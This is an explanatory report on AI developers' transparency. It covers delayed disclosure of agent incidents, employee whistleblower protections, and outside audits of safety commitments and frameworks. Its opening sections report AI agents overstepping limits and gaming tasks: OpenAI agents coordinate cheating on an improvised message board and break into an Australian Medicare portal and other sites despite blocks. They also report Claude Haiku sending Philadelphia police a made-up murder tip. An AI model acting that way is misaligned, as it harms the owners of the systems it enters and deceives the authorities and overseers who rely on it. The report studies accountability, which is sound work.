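The wiki case is the best evidence here that secrecy limits scrutiny. According to Nolan, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The silence may also have done practical harm. In July, during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents again set up an improvised message board to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI says the two episodes were unrelated, but if outside researchers had read about the wiki in June, they would have had some weeks to look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

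### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but apparently no patient records. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by KBIA, dates the breach to July, but documents tabled in the Australian parliament confirm the June date.

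Those documents, nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, make this the best-recorded delay of the year. The government released them in November at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach on 24 September.

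OpenAI attributed its four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have given a short warning first and the details later, though some checking was necessary because a false alarm would also have wasted the agency's time. Altman seems to have accepted part of the criticism. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese recounts a phone call in which Altman conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

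The government shares some of the blame. Its security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and one minister admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day. Although the government owned the hacked system, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

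Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A Japanese report, @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), says Anthropic told the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. The police and the company both made the case public on 9 October. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example text, not trying to deceive anyone, and that its instructions had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

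The public waited roughly as long in Philadelphia as it did for the wiki and Medicare cases, but for different reasons:

| Event | Company apparently unaware | Company knew, public did not | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki posts, from 24 May | 28 days | 75 days | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare breach, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days | Company's email, then the prime minister |
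| Philadelphia tip, 18 July | 72 days | 11 days | Company's call to the police, then statements by both |

The wiki figures are based on the assumption that the visitors on 21 June were OpenAI employees who understood what they saw. The Australian government also had the email for the last two weeks of the Medicare delay.

Most of the Philadelphia delay occurred because Anthropic had not detected the incident. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, because such deadlines usually run from when a company learns of an incident. To detect it sooner, Anthropic would have needed to monitor the model while it worked, or at least read its records earlier. In the wiki case, a deadline could have shortened the delay by more than two months.

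### Openness or pressure?

The companies have also published many cases that no outsider had reported. In July Anthropic began searching its records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet, and a week later it reported three break-ins into other organisations' systems. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment and six reports, all new to the public according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. By 16 October its list had grown to 19 cases, some of them embarrassing. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had tried to block it.

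The timing of these disclosures suggests that the companies were under pressure to make them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI set up its disclosure page after the Hugging Face hack. The company promised the framework the day after Reuters published the wiki story. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, another Reuters report, says that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. Anthropic had less choice about disclosing the Philadelphia tip than its report might suggest, because the police issued a press release that morning.

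Most likely, outside discoveries made the companies search and publish sooner, and the companies then disclosed more than those discoveries forced them to. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been about to expose the hospital download, and a company that wanted only to limit the damage could have stopped at the cases reporters already had. The companies are also reporting events sooner after they happen. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, but the latest happened on 6 October, ten days before Forlini's article.

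OpenAI still decides what goes on the list. Any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes targets of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a little more work, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party count as complex, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The deadlines are therefore firmest where outsiders have the least at stake. Security can justify waiting to publish an unrepaired flaw, but not waiting to tell the system's owner, who has to repair it.

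Outsiders also have to take most of the descriptions on trust. Anthropic's report of 9 October covered several kinds of unintended behaviour on outside websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the report did not name the outside organisations, and that the company said some of them had asked not to be named. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House issued a statement the same day that referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Readers can compare Anthropic's account with a victim's mainly in the Philadelphia case, because the police published their own account.

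### Cases that nobody can count

Anthropic's July review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, including a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, so an outside request helped correct the company's own count.

The late disclosures of 2026 are also an unrepresentative sample, because each incident left traces outside the company, such as in a wiki's edit history or a police inbox. Disputes inside a company usually leave no such traces. Altman's dismissal was an exception because the board had to announce it.

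The number of published cases is a poor basis for comparing companies. A developer that has published nothing may have better-behaved models, or it may not have looked. OpenAI warned that its first reports were neither a full account nor a guide to how often misalignment occurs. It would be more informative to measure what share of the incidents found by outsiders the company had already disclosed. OpenAI had disclosed neither the wiki posts nor the RubyGems intrusion when others reported them, though both came before its framework. Two cases are far too few to estimate how many remain unknown.

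## Can employees warn outsiders?

Employees of AI companies can warn outsiders, but US law protects them only in some cases. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they refused to promise silence. Employees' warnings matter because disputes inside a company rarely leave traces outside it. For example, if a system card reports that a model passed its safety tests, an engineer who ran them may remember that the tests used an earlier checkpoint, or that a manager cut the test plan short in the week before launch. Readers could not learn either fact from the system card.

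Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

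### What keeps employees quiet

Confidentiality agreements forbid employees from revealing non-public information. AI companies need them to protect their code and research, but the terms are often broad enough to cover safety concerns too. Non-disparagement clauses forbid employees from criticizing the company, even when they rely only on public facts.

Equity makes these terms much more powerful. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which "vest", or become the employee's own, over time. Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares until it lists on a stock market or arranges a sale, called a tender offer. If the company can cancel vested shares or exclude someone from a tender offer, it has leverage over former employees.

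Most whistleblower laws protect insiders who report illegal conduct, but many AI risks are legal, so these laws may not protect employees who warn about them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might break out and reach Hugging Face. If the employee had warned a government body, it is unclear whether any federal law would have prevented OpenAI from firing them. A federal statute protects employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the federal government.

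Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

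### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Vox, as quoted by Futurism, found that people who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a second Vox story, from 22 May, which found that in two cases the long, complex exit papers expired after seven days. Most people signed, but when one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company changed its threat and told him it could prevent him from selling his equity.

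The secrecy clause helps explain why the public learned so late about a provision that, by OpenAI's account, dated from 2019. Everyone who signed had promised not to mention it, so the story depended on people who had refused to sign or were willing to leak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, would not sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. Other former employees gave Vox the documents.

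The documents also let outsiders check a public statement by Sam Altman. On 18 May he posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision threatening to do so. But the papers that set up OpenAI's holding company for equity gave it broad powers to take back vested shares, and Business Insider reports that Altman signed them on 10 April 2023. His signature shows that he had access to the information a year earlier, though he may have signed without reading the relevant clauses. In a later court filing by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit, one of them accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

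OpenAI gave way on 23 May, six days after the first story. In a memo described by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the promise, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore refers to a majority of past employees, not all.

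OpenAI kept its confidentiality terms and made no firm promise that critics could take part in future tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

### The four requests in the "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo. Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

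1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise such concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
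4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for companies, because an employee would in practice decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists.

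William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are information that another organisation could use to copy a system. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A company could let staff disclose much of its confidential information without helping a rival.

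AI companies often keep their whistleblowing policies confidential. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Others may have done so since. A published policy lets outsiders see whether staff can go straight to the board or a regulator, and whether the company promises not to search for the source of an anonymous report. It also gives employees a standard to hold the company to, though they would still need evidence that managers follow it.

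### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. In August, the EU began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report breaches of state law, including a developer's violations of SB 315, the state's frontier safety law. The table compares these protections with the leading federal bill.

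| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court order against retaliation; legal fees |
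| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Breaches of state or federal law; substantial and specific dangers to health or safety | Public authorities, courts, managers, directors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in other listed fields | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
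| US federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that expose advanced AI to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

SB 53's special protection is narrow in both whom it covers and which dangers count. It probably covers an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a colleague in marketing who notices a false claim. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who expected a model to break into one company's servers might be unable to show that they feared harm on that scale. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, prefers the federal bill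 because it would protect more people for a wider range of disclosures.

The colleague in marketing may still have some protection. A separate California statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 makes it illegal for developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. An employee is therefore much safer reporting that a company has lied about such a risk than reporting a danger that the company has legally kept secret.

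SB 53 also bars developers from enforcing contracts that prevent protected staff from making the reports in the table. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This rule could decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed executive.

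The EU directive is the only law in the table that expressly protects some statements to the public. Employees may generally go public if they reported to an authority and it failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The employer then has to prove that any punishment had another justification. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it. The Illinois Act has a similar limit, since most frontier developers are based in California.

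If a company makes false statements to investors, employees can use an older option and report securities fraud to the SEC, which may pay them a reward. This could become more useful as AI companies go public, but it applies only if the statement misled investors, however serious the danger is.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill's second definition of an "AI violation" is a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Under this definition, an employee would not have to identify a broken law. LawAI, a legal research group, considers this the bill's most important feature because it fills a significant gap in existing law.

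Employees would need only a reasonable belief that their report was true. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's, could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

The bill would leave two of the letter's requests largely unmet. It does not require companies to set up an anonymous channel or protect disclosures to journalists or the public. Its remedies also may not fully suit AI companies. Courts would double an employee's lost pay, but someone in Kokotajlo's position would probably have to recover lost shares as ordinary damages. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to pass the bill, ideally after closing its remaining gaps.

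Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

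Congress may also weaken the state laws that give employees something to report. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill but opposed accepting it in exchange for a broad ban on state AI laws. They argued that employees would risk their jobs to report conduct that was no longer illegal, and that no enforcement would follow. Grassley's bill would partly answer this objection because its wider definition of a violation would still let employees report dangers. But protecting employees from dismissal does not give any regulator the power to make a company fix those dangers.

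### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and explained why in a post on X. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The post had more than 115 million views within days.

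Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

Coxon's alarm is still evidence of what some insiders believe. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its technology, although he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply may be more useful for oversight, because he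 was a senior employee describing the current state of the company's work, and outsiders can compare his description with Anthropic's other statements.

Neither statement gives an investigator much to check. If Coxon had named a model, a test that Anthropic's safety framework required, and the date someone decided to skip it, a regulator could have asked for the test log and found out whether he was right. A general warning can give politicians a good reason to demand more oversight, but it can't show that a company broke a promise.

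### When a warning is wrong, dangerous or ignored

Employees can make specific accusations and still be mistaken. Someone who watches a model fail a test may not know that another team added a safeguard before release. Ilya Sutskever had not checked some of the accusations in his memo about Altman. A reasonable-belief standard rightly protects honest mistakes, because few employees can see enough records to be certain. Since a protected report may be wrong, it should usually start an investigation, and the company should have a chance to answer.

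Disclosure can also do harm. An employee who published the details of a security flaw or a test on biological weapons might help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. This risk is a strong reason to send such material to a regulator first, but a much weaker reason to keep it inside the company. The risk hardly applies to a statement that managers overruled the safety team, because an employee can usually make that statement without technical detail.

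Employees who report anonymously can still be identified. If only five people saw a test result, their manager may be able to guess which of them reported it. Removing identifying details protects the employee but gives the investigator less to follow up.

A warning also needs a recipient who can act on it. A manager may be the person responsible for the problem, and a regulator may have no AI specialists or no right to demand the company's records. Even a clear message can stall, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. California's attorney general can sue developers that violate SB 53. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must report each year, in anonymous and combined form, on warnings from protected employees. If those reports also include the number of warnings that led to an investigation, outsiders can judge whether the channel works.

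## Do AI companies' public safety statements match what outsiders can check?

Outsiders can check some of what AI companies say about safety, but mostly against other things the same companies have published. Researchers have found promises that companies weakened, dropped or failed to keep. In many other cases, they can't tell whether a company broke a promise or just published nothing about it.

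### How the companies talk about safety

In *What is Safety?*, a paper for the computing conference CHI, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results, leaving out advertising, duplicates and anything by outside authors. Two of them agreed on a set of labels, such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations", and one then applied these to every document. They used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language gives a speaker authority and what the speaker leaves out.

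The three companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but they were much vaguer about who is accountable when a model does harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The companies also described safety as a process that never ends, which De and colleagues think leaves them room to fail. Anthropic compared the testing of AI with site inspections at nuclear power stations. This makes oversight of the industry sound stricter than it is, since AI developers generally have no government inspectors on site.

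Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and in 180 research publications. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 16 of the articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%). In 2024, the peak year, the articles contained "safe" or "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most often announced a new compliance chief, whose job title at Uber had included the word.

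Wilfley and colleagues report finding significant "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for reputation and not as a real constraint, but their counts don't support so strong a conclusion. A company can protect privacy or test for bias without writing "ethics", and annual counts also rise when a company publishes more. Counting single words can also mislead. OpenAI used "policy" very often in 2017 and 2018, but mostly in the technical sense of a rule by which a program chooses its actions, which the researchers noticed by reading the surrounding phrases. They leave the comparison between OpenAI's words and its practice to future work.

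De and colleagues are more cautious. They saw no internal documents and warn that their readings are interpretations that don't generalise. Neither method could show whether a company's conduct was good or bad.

Some of the quoted statements are easier to check than others. Dated work records could confirm or refute OpenAI's statement that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished, but no work record could settle whether its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, as it also said.

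### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their limits, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, a company earned the point if it named such a team and published evidence that the team had either enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480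 decisions, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The average score is 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract and 52% on the journal's web page. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection received.

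The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 got no points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual company scores fit the lower figure. They concede that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it, so a zero is poor evidence of bad security. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could say more without helping thieves.

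High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any helpful step, even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta's later settlement over child safety suggests that the point was weak evidence that children were safe, though it doesn't show that the researchers misapplied their rule.

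The scores also can't show what the commitments achieved, because a company may have earned points for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company kept them. They also suggest that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after signing.

### Safety frameworks and the missing auditors

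*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

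Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall seems to be a choice. This is clearest for governance, where copying the best promises would score 75% but the median was 20%. Banks and airlines have long known how to run a risk committee, but nobody has a settled method yet for measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

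Internal audit was almost entirely absent, and seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on it. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general procedures, which include independent internal audit. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine AI risks or only paperwork. Some companies may have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, but the frameworks give outsiders no reason to assume so. All 12 companies also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

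The Emirati company G42's framework came third, but this result calls for some caution because SaferAI helped the company write the framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

They also compared successive versions of two frameworks. Google DeepMind replaced the councils named in its February 2025 version with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". The new version also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether its practices changed or only its wording.

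### Grades from seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on a survey of the companies and on public evidence up to 3 June, including news reports.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

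Five companies answered the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the four that did not, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the last four places. Companies that neglect safety may also ignore surveys about it, but the reviewers also had less evidence on these four, which may have lowered their grades. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the grades alone.

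The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release models openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it would not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

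The Future of Life Institute finds that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety while their companies' commercial decisions and positions on legislation conflict with those reassurances. This judgement is plausible but hard to check, because the institute publishes only averages of its seven reviewers' grades, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

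One of its smaller findings is that Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Scoring only the policy would have missed this.

### The transparency index

Unlike the other scores, the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. Its 2025 edition, which found a sharp fall in disclosure, was still the newest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. Exame points out that a company's openness is not a reliable guide to the quality of its models.

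Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, shows that cooperation fell too. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and used an AI agent to help look for anything they had missed.

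Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, followed by Meta's, which fell by 29. Changes to the indicators may account for some of each fall. The drop in cooperation is harder to explain this way, since it doesn't depend on how anyone scored the answers.

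### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Other clauses already weakened this promise. One allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Another left the final decision to insiders. A third provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not of whether the risk was acceptable.

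Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. Rivals' behaviour, previously grounds for an exception, became part of the main rule. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it believes that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is serious. Version 3 also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the strictest safeguards, which Anthropic had required of itself, are now recommendations for the industry. In return, the company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review.

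Anthropic explained the change at length. It mainly argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements without help.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore its old commitment. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further and said that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Dropping a promise to pause removes an obstacle to such a plan but is not evidence that one exists.

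Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company first published the policy and AI companies were already racing. The old promise would have become hard to keep only once models came close to the thresholds. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that a promise of this kind gives little assurance if the company that made it can withdraw it.

If Anthropic believes that only joint action works, it should support rules that bind every developer, and outsiders can check whether it does. The institute does not list Anthropic among the companies whose positions on legislation contradict their safety messages. Its absence from that list is consistent with the company's explanation, but doesn't show that the risks Anthropic now accepts are small.

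The revision also lets Anthropic continue, without breaking a promise, in some circumstances where the old policy would have required it to stop. Its record of keeping commitments could therefore improve while its conduct becomes less cautious. A compliance score means little unless readers also know how demanding the promises were and whether the company changed them shortly before they would have applied.

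### Why a quiet company can rank below a careless one

Suppose a rubric scores developers on what they publish about ten safety practices. One developer follows nine of them but publishes evidence of only three, so it scores 30%. Another publishes policies on eight but follows only two, and it scores 80%. The second developer ranks higher, though a customer worried about safety would want to know that the first follows more of the practices.

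All four scoring projects have some version of this problem because they rely on public information. They differ in whether known bad conduct can lower a company's score.

| Scores by | What earns points | Effect of bad conduct that outsiders know about |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence of an action, published by the company | None if the company also took a helpful step |
| Stelling and colleagues | A written promise in the safety framework | None unless the company changes the text |
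| Stanford CRFM | Information the company discloses | None, since the index measures only disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | Reviewers' judgement of public evidence and survey answers | Can lower the grade |

Even reviewers who consider companies' conduct can only judge what is public. OpenAI's agents had begun posting on the German wiki ten days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but this was not yet public. In July the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. That ranking may still be fair, since it partly reflects a broad set of tests, but the reviewers made it without knowing about the wiki posts, one of the year's most revealing failures.

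The rankings also differ. OpenAI came first of 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, but last among the six developers scored in all three editions of the transparency index. One reason is that Wang and colleagues gave points for actions such as testing by outsiders, while the index scores disclosure of details such as model size and training data sources. Similarly, Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind on safety frameworks but well behind it in the Future of Life Institute's grades. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the institute also considers research and other evidence.

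These scores are still somewhat informative. Publishing evidence of a good practice usually takes little effort and helps a company's reputation, so a company's silence is some reason for suspicion, at least where security does not require it. Stelling and colleagues defend their method similarly, arguing that they chose practices companies ought to document in public.

They also accept that, without independent auditing, outsiders can't tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that promises a lot. Assessors with access to non-public records could tell them apart. Until such audits happen, the scores are best used to decide which statements to check when a company scores high and what to ask it when it scores low.

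### What would establish safety-washing

To establish safety-washing, an investigator would need a statement that led people to think a product was safe or that the company gave safety high priority, and evidence that this was false when the company made the statement. To show that it was deliberate, the investigator would also need evidence that the people who approved the statement knew it was false. (What a court would require is a separate question.)

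xAI's framework committed it to share its evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Public evidence is enough to show that xAI broke this commitment, but not that it never intended to keep it, since the company might have run out of time or changed its mind.

The change to xAI's thresholds is more suspicious. A draft of its framework set specific levels of dangerous capability. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's levels for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Outsiders have not seen an internal message from that summer asking for the levels to be removed because Grok 4 had crossed them, which would be strong evidence that xAI was adjusting its public standards to fit its product. They also have not seen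 a record of security experts explaining that the levels measured the wrong thing, which would point towards an honest correction.

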